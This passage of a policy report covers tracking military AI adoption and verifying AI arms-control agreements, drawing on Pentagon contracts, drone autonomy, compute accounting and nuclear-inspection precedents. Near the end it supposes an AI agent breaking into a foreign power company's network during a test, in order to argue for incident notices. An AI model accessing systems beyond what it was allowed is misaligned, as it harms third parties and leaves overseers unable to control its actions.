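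One of the released documents shows how hard it can be to establish what a contract says. It describes special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely refuse a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the news site had requested only final contracts and that nothing marked the document as a draft. When reporters asked about the phrase, a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not final. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording and removed it when the company objected.

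By either account, the document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model. If OpenAI is right, the document ranks with a request for proposal as evidence, although it looks like a contract. The later agreement for classified networks, signed on 27 February 2026, has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text below it.

The same problem affects claims about what the contracts forbid. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The Intercept says the deal ultimately permits anything the government considers legal. Outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate without the full text of the contracts.

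### Delivery, removal and use

Armed forces may also sign a contract months before the product is delivered. After President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, Claude was still the only model working on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts, but their models were not ready.

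On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on these networks. MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026) lists seven companies, while Harris and Cho count eight as of the same date. Both sources count agreements, and some of the companies, such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, are better known for chips and cloud computing than for models, so neither count shows how many models officers could use.

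The February order was a poor guide to what the armed forces did next. Trump gave it after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. But the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). An analyst who relied on the announced policy would have wrongly estimated that almost no one in the armed forces was using Claude during the war.

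In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven, the command system built by the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote that the Pentagon was still struggling to remove Claude and that it was unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. But the two articles they link to for the struggle date from March, so they do not contradict Michael's estimate. Michael did not say what the 90 percent measured, which could be programs, users or the amount of work, and the remaining tenth could contain the systems that are hardest to replace.

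The unclassified platform GenAI.mil shows that knowing a tool was delivered may tell an analyst little about how it is used. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring him a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription, partly because GenAI.mil does not let users build AI agents. Yet a Navy photograph in the same article shows a GenAI.mil team teaching sailors to build agents in July. An analyst who saw only the photograph would have concluded that the fleet had agents. The sailors may have had access that the official lacked, or they may have been learning a skill they could not yet use at work.

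Evidence from tests may become scarcer. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says that the Pentagon has halved the office that oversees operational testing, and that proper testing usually takes longer than the schedules of the four 2025 contracts seem to allow. If she is right, more systems will reach units without a test report, and analysts should not treat delivery as proof that a system passed its tests.

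### Counting the Pentagon's own AI

An inventory kept by the armed forces should make most of this detective work unnecessary. American civilian agencies publish lists of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt. It keeps an internal inventory, which GAO told it to improve in 2022.

An auditor can test an inventory in two ways. One is to take the systems on the list and check whether each exists and contains AI. The other is to use contracts, software licences or network records to find systems that contain AI, and check whether they are on the list. Suppose the inventory has 500 entries and 90 percent of a random sample are genuine. The auditor then searches a random sample of bases and offices and finds 120 AI systems, of which only 72, or 60 percent, are in the inventory. The same correction as for missed papers then gives a true total of about 500 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 750 systems.

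Many audits check only the items on the list, because that is cheaper. Such an audit would have found the inventory 90 percent correct and missed the 300 systems that nobody had recorded. Finding unrecorded systems requires access to bases and networks, which the Pentagon can give its own auditors but a rival would be unlikely to give foreigners.

Each entry should also record how far adoption has progressed. "AI for maintenance" could describe an idea, a pilot project on one ship or software that every squadron uses. An inventory that lists all three in the same way is little better than a keyword search.

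### A command that does not exist yet

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* explains that Congress still has to approve it and that the target date is 1 October 2027. Some headlines, including The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, gave the impression that the command already existed. Nobody has said who will lead it or how it will work with the drone programmes the services already run.

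The announcement is therefore on the strategy rung, though it is stronger evidence than most speeches because Hegseth followed it with a memo that sets a date, and a Senate committee has approved a defence bill that includes such a command. It would be much stronger evidence if Congress passed the bill, or if existing units and their budgets moved to the new command. Anyone counting "autonomous warfare units" before then would add one to the American total, although the announcement itself added no drones.

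The higher rungs already have some entries. The Vanguard USA reports that the military uses uncrewed boats for surveillance in the Middle East and that its Southern Command has set up an autonomous warfare branch. The boats are evidence of use, but not of how autonomously they operate.

### Why a drone does not show its autonomy

As with other smart weapons, a drone's autonomy depends mostly on software, which observers cannot see and which can change with an update. A drone can also be autonomous in one function and not in another. Many drones hold their altitude and fly home without help, but an observer cannot infer from this whether they can pick a target.

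Ukraine is the best-known case of drone warfare, and The Straits Times cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties. A soldier can steer a small drone into a trench by watching its video feed, with no AI involved, so the estimate doesn't show how many attacks used AI, although it is sometimes taken as a measure of AI in war.

An autonomous weapon need not contain modern AI. China's ASN-301 is a copy of the Israeli Harpy, according to Fedasiuk and colleagues. The Harpy is a decades-old weapon that circles over an area and dives at enemy radars when it detects their signals. It needs only a fairly simple radio receiver to choose its target without human input. A count of AI systems might therefore leave out such a weapon even though a treaty on autonomous weapons might cover it.

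Behaviour in combat gives better clues. If soldiers jam a drone's radio link and it still follows a moving vehicle, it may be steering itself by recognising the vehicle. The soldiers would have to rule out a fibre-optic cable, which lets the pilot keep control despite jamming. Wreckage can contain a powerful processor, which shows that the drone could have run recognition software. To find out whether it did, engineers would have to recover the software from the drone's memory, and even then they might not know whether the operator had switched it on.

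Software that recommends targets may leave no wreckage. Probasco and colleagues name Israel's Lavender and Gospel and Ukraine's Delta as AI systems that support military decisions. Outsiders learned about Lavender largely from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists in 2024, and the Israeli army disputed important parts of their accounts. Such accounts can reach the top rung directly, but they depend on a few people's memories and motives.

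### Databases of weapons and countries

If a database of autonomous weapons gives each weapon one label, such as "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous", its compilers often have little evidence to use except the manufacturer's brochure. Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers, and armies may play it down to avoid criticism. Nearly all the vehicle contracts that Fedasiuk and colleagues studied described the product as "intelligent", but the researchers could not tell what this intelligence consisted of.

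A more useful database would have separate entries for navigation, target recognition and the decision to attack. Each entry would give the claim, the source, the date and the level of evidence. It would also record the software version where possible, since a single update can make an entry wrong. Many fields would be marked "unknown", which would show users how few conclusions the database can support.

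Databases of countries raise similar problems. The *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026) covers 73 countries, not including the United States and China, and reports military AI activity in all 73. The coding rules explain much of this result. The tracker includes countries with large armies or military budgets, middle powers, and "any other country with documented defense-AI activity". Countries in the last group were included because they have activity, so they can't count as evidence of how common it is.

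"Activity" is also broadly defined. A country can qualify because its military uses a large AI model, or because a developer is "credibly positioned" to supply one to its intelligence services. A domestic drone programme can count too, although according to the tracker, the details for each country hedge cases that rest on drones alone. A country whose intelligence services might one day buy a model can therefore get the same mark as one whose army has used AI to choose targets. Every country has the mark, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

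The strategy column varies more. The tracker finds an official strategy or policy in 54 of the countries, which leaves 19 with activity but no policy document. The rule here is also generous, since it counts any national AI strategy with implications for security. Even so, the 19 add to the evidence that countries do not go through the stages of military AI adoption one at a time.

The tracker's most useful part is probably the list of deals behind the marks, which is drawn from press releases, government announcements, defence journalism and think-tank research from 2024 to 2026. An analyst can assign each deal to a rung, which would take a few weeks for 73 countries. The result would show which armed forces have only signed a deal and which have put a system into service.

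### Combining several clues

One clue rarely settles the matter, so analysts have to combine them. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a rival army has issued target-recognition software to its drone units, and starts with a 30 percent probability that it has. She then finds a tender for courses on such software, a notice awarding a contract for it, and a newspaper report that a brigade has received it. (The case is invented.)

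For each clue, she estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely she would be to see the clue if the army had issued the software than if it had not. She gives the tender a ratio of only 2, because armies ask for many things they never receive. She gives the award notice 3 and the newspaper report 4. To combine them, she converts the starting probability into odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43, and multiplies the odds by each ratio. She then divides the resulting odds by the odds plus one to get a probability.

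| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Tender for training courses | 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| Contract award notice | 3 | 2.57 | 72% |
| Newspaper report of delivery | 4 | 10.29 | 91% |

The 91 percent is correct only if the clues are independent, apart from their common connection to the question. Suppose the analyst calls the reporter and learns that he had seen no software and spoken to nobody in the brigade, but had read the award notice and assumed that delivery had followed. His report then adds nothing to the notice, its ratio falls to 1, and the probability goes back to 72 percent. If he had also spoken to a supplier who was vague about dates, a ratio of 1.5 might be fair, and the probability would be 79 percent.

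The starting estimate also matters. If the starting probability is 10 percent, three independent clues raise it to 73 percent instead of 91. Two analysts can therefore agree on every clue and still reach different conclusions, and they will find out why sooner if both write down their starting estimates.

The analyst should also trace every clue to the person who saw something or the document that recorded it, and count clues with the same origin only once. For example, the claim that the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for war appeared in DefenseScoop in September and, by way of CNBC, in Freedom Bunker in November. Both times it came from Michael, who speaks for one side in the dispute with Anthropic, so the two reports count as one clue. An account from officers who work with Maven every day would be a second clue.

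## Turning tracking data into treaty verification

Under a treaty, an estimate like that analyst's becomes one input to a procedure the parties have agreed on. They define what they are limiting, declare what they have, compare the declarations with independent estimates, inspect, try to explain any discrepancies, and judge whether each party has complied. Tracking data can help at every step, but much more at some than at others.

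### From a definition to a judgement

The hypothetical treaty from the first section caps each site at 100,000 advanced chips and requires states to declare every site with more than 5,000. Its negotiators must first define "advanced". If they set the threshold at the speed of Nvidia's H100, a developer could buy a larger number of slightly slower chips and stay within the treaty. Trackers who know how many slower chips exist, and who owns them, can tell the negotiators how much computing power each possible threshold would exclude.

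Each state then declares its sites, listing the location of each and the number and type of chips there. Tracking can encourage honest declarations, because an official who is tempted to leave out a building has to consider whether the other side has already photographed it.

Tracking helps verification most when the parties compare declarations with independent estimates. Suppose a state declares 60,000 chips at a site where trackers estimate 100,000. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, the true number is probably between 71,000 and 140,000, so the state should explain its declaration. A declaration of 80,000 would need no explanation because it falls within that range. Totals can be more precise than estimates for single sites. If the errors at 25 similar sites are independent, an error of 40 percent at each site becomes an error of about 8 percent in the total. The error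 doesn't shrink if the trackers assumed the wrong power per chip at every site, because every estimate is then wrong in the same direction.

The same comparison helps inspectors decide where to go. Once they are inside, their own count replaces the trackers' estimate. If they find 8,000 fewer chips than the state declared, the missing ones may have failed, gone back to the manufacturer or moved to another site. Trackers can test some of these explanations, for example by checking whether the owner ordered replacements.

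*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a CSET paper, quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary. He considered verification effective if it detects any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. By that standard, 200 chips above the cap would warrant only a letter. But 30,000 undeclared chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months, so inspectors would have to find them sooner.

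### How the IAEA checks a declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with these steps. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material, sealing containers and installing cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and plans its inspections to detect a loss of that size.

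Until the 1990s, nuclear inspectors mostly checked what a state had declared. They regularly visited the declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq secretly worked on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at the same complex. They learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

In response, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it also declare their uranium mines, research on making nuclear fuel, factories for certain equipment, and exports of that equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice. Analysts compare the declarations and inspection findings with outside information, using a model of the known routes from uranium ore to a bomb and the materials, equipment and skills each requires.

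Trade data can reveal a mismatch between two declarations. If one state reports exporting vacuum pumps for enrichment and the buyer has declared no plant that could use them, the analysts have reason to ask why. Some manufacturers also tell the IAEA about suspicious enquiries, including orders they refused, which would not appear in customs records.

In 2004, IAEA analysts found scientific papers by current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority that described work the country had not reported. After questions and visits, Egypt acknowledged unreported uranium and small experiments. The IAEA criticised the failure to report but later stopped treating the matter as outstanding. The papers were good evidence that Egypt's declaration was incomplete, but they did little to show that it had a weapons programme.

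In Syria, the IAEA combined several kinds of evidence. Israel bombed a building near Dair Alzour in September 2007, and Syria said it had been a non-nuclear military site. IAEA analysts studied satellite images from before and after the attack and examined what Syria had tried to buy. Syria had cleared the ruins by the time of the only inspection, in June 2008, but the inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. In May 2011, almost four years after the bombing, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Its board then made the political decision to find Syria in breach of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

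For states without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally concludes only that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It has concluded that all nuclear material did so in more than 70 states that have a protocol, usually after years of evaluation. An AI inspectorate would also have to distinguish between confirming how a country uses its declared chips and confirming how it uses all of its chips.

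Verification of an AI treaty would also lack an equivalent of uranium particles, which nuclear inspectors can find by swabbing a wall years after the equipment is gone. A training run leaves no such residue, and the evidence of it consists mostly of files that the owner can delete.

### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which resembled it. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, so *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) goes too far in calling them "externally identical". But their first stages looked alike from outside, the same plant at Votkinsk assembled both missiles, and both travelled in closed canisters. The Soviet Union could in theory have gone on making SS-20s under cover of legal SS-25 production.

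The negotiators therefore put American inspectors at the factory gates around the clock for up to 13 years. The inspectors could measure any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, use X-rays to see part of a missile through its canister, and have eight canisters a year opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah.

At former SS-20 bases that now housed SS-25s, inspectors used neutron detectors to check which missile a canister held. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the two missiles produced different neutron patterns outside the canister. The readings revealed little else about the warheads.

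American satellites had found the SS-20 bases long before the treaty, so Washington could check the number of deployed missiles, but satellites were much less useful for counting spare missiles in storage. Moscow declared a total of about 650 SS-20s, and some American estimates had been far higher. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had 24 SS-23s, another banned type. Moscow had left them out of its declared baseline and said it had transferred them before signing. Inspectors who visited only the declared sites would not have found them.

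Fujimoto and Benz doubt that AI has anything like the neutron detector. Researchers can't yet examine a model's internal workings and produce evidence of future harm that all experts would accept. But some physical measurements might work for narrower questions.

### Checking a data centre without reading its code

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, covers three tasks: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and making sure a tested model is the real one.

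The low-tech way to locate chips is to send inspectors to count them and install cameras that show whether any leave. States could begin this immediately if they let the inspectors in. The remote timing checks described earlier would be less intrusive. Both methods work only if someone also tracks new chips from the factory, because nobody would notice that a chip was missing if it had never been recorded.

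For the second task, inspectors would first set aside sites too small to matter. At the others, they could use "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and the inspectors check parts of it, for example by repeating some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. They then assess whether the unexplained chip time is enough to commit a violation.

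If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If inspectors confirm how 80 percent of them were used, 43 million remain unexplained, which is too few for the forbidden run. But a developer can pause training and resume it later, and after two quarters the unexplained chip-hours total 86 million. Even if inspectors confirmed 90 percent each quarter, the total would pass 69 million within a year. Inspectors therefore need to keep a running total of unexplained chip-hours across all sites that could work together.

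A limit on data links is most similar to the neutron detector. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its parameters, while sending a text answer to a user takes very little data. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but allow only a slow connection to anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the code. But developers are learning to train over slower connections, so a limit that works now may be too high later.

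The third task is to confirm that the model a state submits for testing is the one it uses, because a state could submit a harmless model and use a different one. Some current chips have a protected area that runs only approved code. Both states could approve the test, and the protected area could confirm that the tested file is the one in use, without revealing either state's secrets to the other. However, current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. The tests are also immature, so even if the tested model is the model in use and scores well, it might be dangerous.

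*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks, on the theory that several imperfect ones can cover for each other:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips did;
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips and compare it with the declared work;
- sensors that estimate total chip use, for example from electricity;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
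- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

If three layers each missed a violation 30 percent of the time and their failures were independent, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. The paper calls the layers "largely independent", which seems fair for a declared data centre but less convincing for a hidden one. A hidden data centre has no interception devices or sensors, and a government could staff it with people who are unlikely to talk. That leaves mainly intelligence and chip tracking. The paper lists satellite images and open sources only as supplements to the six layers, but they could provide the first clue to a hidden building.

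### Checking an AI function inside a weapon

These proposals concern thousands of chips working for months, so they would not help an inspector who wants to know whether a drone can open fire by itself. Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only part of the drone, because no army will show a rival all of a drone's software and inspectors could not understand all of it anyway. A drone contains separate subsystems for navigation, communication, targeting and firing, each with its own software.

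The owner would therefore divide the drone into closed "quarantine zones" and open "verification zones". Inspectors assume that AI may control anything in a closed zone. The firing mechanism is in an open zone, where they can read the code and trace every command to its source. The drone passes only if a command to fire must come from an operator's radio signal, not from a closed zone, and the inspectors can follow that signal all the way.

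The owner could update the software after the inspection. Mittelsteadt suggests recording a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if anyone alters even one character. Inspectors could compare it with a new hash a year later. A different hash would mean that the software had changed, but the change might be a harmless repair. Mittelsteadt also suggests monitoring the faint electromagnetic radiation electronics emit when running code, and describes all these ideas as possibilities for engineers to investigate.

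The difficulty with the reported Trump–Xi rule is that even a perfect inspection would show only that a person has to send the command, not whether the person thought about it.

The table separates what states could use now from what still needs work.

| Method | What exists | What needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Ready, if the host agrees | Very little |
| Remote location checks | The timing method | Keys that a state cannot extract from a chip |
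| Compute accounting | Registers and power meters | Shared trusted computers; ways to detect faked work |
| Limits on data links | Most of the hardware | Trials against developers who try to get around them |
| Protected model tests | Early versions in current chips | Protection against states; better tests |
| Interception devices | Possibly some suitable equipment | Devices both sides trust; analysis of the data |
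| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready, with precedents | How well they work when a state threatens its staff |
| Zones inside weapons | A design on paper; ordinary hashing | Trials on real weapons |

The methods that are ready depend on access or on people's courage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that access can often replace missing technology. That would leave engineers with less to develop, but diplomats would have to obtain the access.

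### Two hundred declared sites

Inspectors with full access still cannot go everywhere. Suppose that states have declared 200 sites, that ten of them violate the treaty, and that the inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance of missing all ten violators is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

so the chance of catching at least one is 66 percent. To reach 95 percent, the inspectors would have to visit 51 sites. If only one site violated the treaty, 20 visits would catch it 10 percent of the time.

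If five of the ten violators are not on the declared list, the same 20 visits have a 41 percent chance of catching at least one of the other five. If all ten are off the list, the chance is zero even if the inspectors visit all 200 sites.

Tracking can change this result because it can find undeclared sites. In the case with five violators on the declared list and five off it, suppose trackers give the inspectors a second list of 25 suspicious undeclared buildings, of which four are violators and 21 (84 percent) are not. If the inspectors move five of their 20 visits to buildings chosen at random from the trackers' list, their chance of catching a violator still rises from 41 to 74 percent. If every violator is undeclared and four of them are on the trackers' list, the chance rises from zero to 62 percent.

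This works only if the treaty lets inspectors enter undeclared buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties the right to demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any place, but no party used it in the convention's first 25 years. A tracker's list is of little use if governments are afraid to request inspections based on it.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they visit. They probably would if the treaty limited the number of chips. If the violation were in software and they recognised it only half the time, the original 66 percent would fall to about 40 percent.

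### Is counting really a precondition?

States have signed arms control agreements without first counting the weapons involved. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without requiring states to declare stockpiles or accept inspections. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, so it had less to lose if others cheated.

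The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected the real cause, and the United States raised the matter publicly. But the convention's only remedies were consultations or a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The West learned how large the programme was from a scientist who defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

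Better tracking might have raised more suspicion, but without a right of inspection it would not have confirmed or dispelled it. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, but for a long time fewer than half of them did. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The convention has probably still done some good, since most parties seem never to have built biological weapons. It shows that states can ban something without a baseline, but may then be unable to tell who is complying.

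SALT I, also from 1972, supports the precondition claim better. Its interim agreement stopped both sides from building more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Soviet delegation would not supply figures for its own forces, so the negotiators used American tracking data instead, based largely on satellite images. The Soviets first provided their own numbers for SALT II, seven years later.

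States can also establish a baseline after they sign a treaty. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. The IAEA went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant to find out whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium. This worked because the records still existed and the government cooperated.

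The INF Treaty shows why a ban requires less counting than a limit on numbers. It banned all the missiles it covered, so after the last ones were destroyed in 1991, any that were found were a violation, however wrong the original estimates had been.

Tracking is therefore not a precondition for signing an agreement. It is more or less a precondition for a numerical limit that the parties intend to verify, although they could do some of the counting later if the records survive. Governments can prepare for such a limit cheaply by requiring their own developers to keep records of chip purchases and use. They don't have to share the records with anyone until there is a treaty.

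### What an autonomous weapons instrument would need

A November 2026 decision gives the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons until 2028 to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The decision's text avoids the word "negotiate". A group of government experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not clearly ordered negotiations.

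The experts work by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block the result. In an October vote in a General Assembly committee, 163 states supported negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States wants a non-binding text, which it says would be easier to revise as technology changes.

At the November conference, the parties also endorsed a set of "elements" for the instrument. These define a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in. The definition excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and timing. Under the elements, states should restrict the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, keep the weapon under responsible human command, and be able to switch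 it off where feasible.

An investigator checking an attack against these elements would need to know who chose the target or type of target, and when. She would also need the limits on time and area, the software version, and a record of what the weapon did and of any attempt to stop it. Outside trackers can supply almost none of this. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in an attack, so an outsider may not even know whether the instrument covers the weapon. Trackers can establish when and where an attack took place, examine wreckage, and list the weapon types that seem worth asking about.

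The drafts do little to fill the gap. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, encouraged states to share their practices for legally reviewing weapons and required them to investigate incidents internally. It did not provide for declarations, inspections or international investigations. It would have let states keep unlawful autonomous weapons only for training and for developing countermeasures, in the smallest number necessary. An outsider would need an inventory to check whether states complied.

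The experts' final report of September 2026 demands less. It no longer mentions design and development, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report. Traceability is probably the worst loss for verification, because if a weapon doesn't record who decided what, even a government that wants to prove its innocence has no evidence to show.

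The experts could still ask for a modest amount of data. For each type of weapon, a state could declare which functions work without an operator and confirm that its lawyers have reviewed the weapon. It could also log every mission and deposit a hash of the log with a neutral body the same day, without revealing anything about the operation. If another state later alleged an unlawful attack, the accused state could show the log to an agreed investigator, who would recalculate the hash to check that the log had not changed. The accused state could have falsified the log before depositing the hash, or could refuse to show it, but it could not rewrite the log undetected after learning what it was accused of.

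## Sharing information between rival states

Most information about military AI can help a rival as soon as it is shared, and the sender can't take it back. A list of data centres might convince a rival that a state is keeping within a limit, but it also gives the rival's planners a list of targets. A hash of a mission log is an exception, because the log's contents stay secret until the state that made it chooses to disclose them.

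### Why proving restraint can be dangerous

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, after losing the Gulf War, but kept obstructing the UN inspectors who came to check. Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react. He also suspected the inspectors of spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, so he was at least partly right. Full cooperation would have cleared Iraq of most of the charges, but it would also have shown Iran and the United States how vulnerable the country was.

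Iraq is one of three cases in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, the political scientists whose trade-off Lamberth and Scharre cite. Arming is expensive, and two rivals that both arm may end up no safer than before, so they should often prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman use a model to explain why they seldom make one. If a deal allows too little monitoring, either state could arm in secret, so neither trusts the other to comply. If it allows too much, the monitored state becomes easier to attack and would rather pay for an arms race. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring can provide enough assurance of compliance without making the monitored state too vulnerable. The other two cases are the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the three cases account for almost 40 percent of the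 world's arming over two centuries.

The room for a deal can be narrow. In an invented example, two states would each save $10 billion a year by capping their data centres. Each wants at least an 80 percent chance of catching a violation within the year, and a single inspection has a 20 percent chance of catching one. If inspections are independent, seven give a 79 percent chance and eight give 83 percent (1 − 0.8⁸). But each inspection also reveals something about the host's defences, which the host has to spend $1 billion to offset. Ten inspections would wipe out the host's savings, so the two states can agree only on eight or nine a year.

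In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies leave more room for a deal than others. The first factor is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors need to see more. In the example, if an inspection had only a 10 percent chance of catching a violation, the states would need 16 inspections, more than either could afford. The second factor is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. The deeper it is, the more an inspection reveals about other things. If each inspection cost the host $2 billion, it would accept four at most, and the deal would fail even with the original detection rate.

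### Chips, models and weapon software

Both variables were favorable for nuclear missiles in silos. The missiles had no civilian use, and the other side could count them without learning much about the rest of the armed forces. The variables are mostly unfavorable for AI, but the problems differ between chips, models and weapon software.

The same chips can switch between civilian and military work within a day, so verifying a ban on military use would require very intrusive inspections. Negotiators could instead limit all advanced chips regardless of use, though the civilian economy would then bear much of the cost. Inspections could also expose civilian secrets, since one data centre may hold those of thousands of customers. But rivals could learn little about what those customers are doing from the number of chips, so they could exchange counts long before they would be willing to exchange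 records of use.

AI models are worse on both variables, because the same file can translate a menu or help plan an air strike, and a rival that obtained the file could run it. States could still exchange test methods without handing over a model.

Weapon software is clearly military, but it is hard to tell a permitted function from a forbidden one. The code that would show the difference is integrated with the weapon's sensors, radio links and tactics, so an enemy who read it might learn how to jam or deceive the weapon. A state can safely reveal which functions work without an operator, but very little of the code.

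Both theories are somewhat too pessimistic if readers take openness to be a single quantity, because a state can often reveal one fact and protect another. The danger also depends on what the rival already knows. Washington would lose almost nothing by telling Beijing where Colossus 2 is, because anyone can look up its location and estimated power. It would lose more by revealing a small site inside a mountain, which Beijing might not know about. A state whose forces can survive an attack can also be more open with less risk. The superpowers could let each other count their silos partly because they also had missiles on submarines, which were very hard to find. A large data centre can't move and is difficult to protect, so a state that depends on a few of them has more reason to be secretive.

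### What rivals could exchange

The table ranks six kinds of information by how much they would help a rival understand a state's conduct and how much they would expose. The grades are rough judgements and assume two states that expect to remain rivals.

| Rank | Information | Benefit | Exposure | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points of contact | High in a crisis, low otherwise | Almost none | Nobody answers |
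| 2 | Incident notices | High | Medium: a notice admits a failure and may show how to repeat it | The government may not know about the incident |
| 3 | Test methods | Medium | Low for general methods, high for questions about building weapons | A developer can train a model to pass |
| 4 | Policies | Low to medium | Very low | A policy may not describe practice |
| 5 | Budget totals | Low to medium | Low | The two sides count different things |
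| 6 | Data-centre lists | High if there is a limit to check | High | The list leaves out the sites that matter most |

Incident notices are a high priority because an accident with an AI agent can look like an attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it. A prompt notice would give Chinese investigators something to check, though it would not prove the American government's innocence. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such unauthorised access would probably trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer notices, and some would come too late to prevent a misunderstanding.

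Triolo also points out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. American rules are still patchy. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, which is much too long for a notice meant to calm a foreign government.

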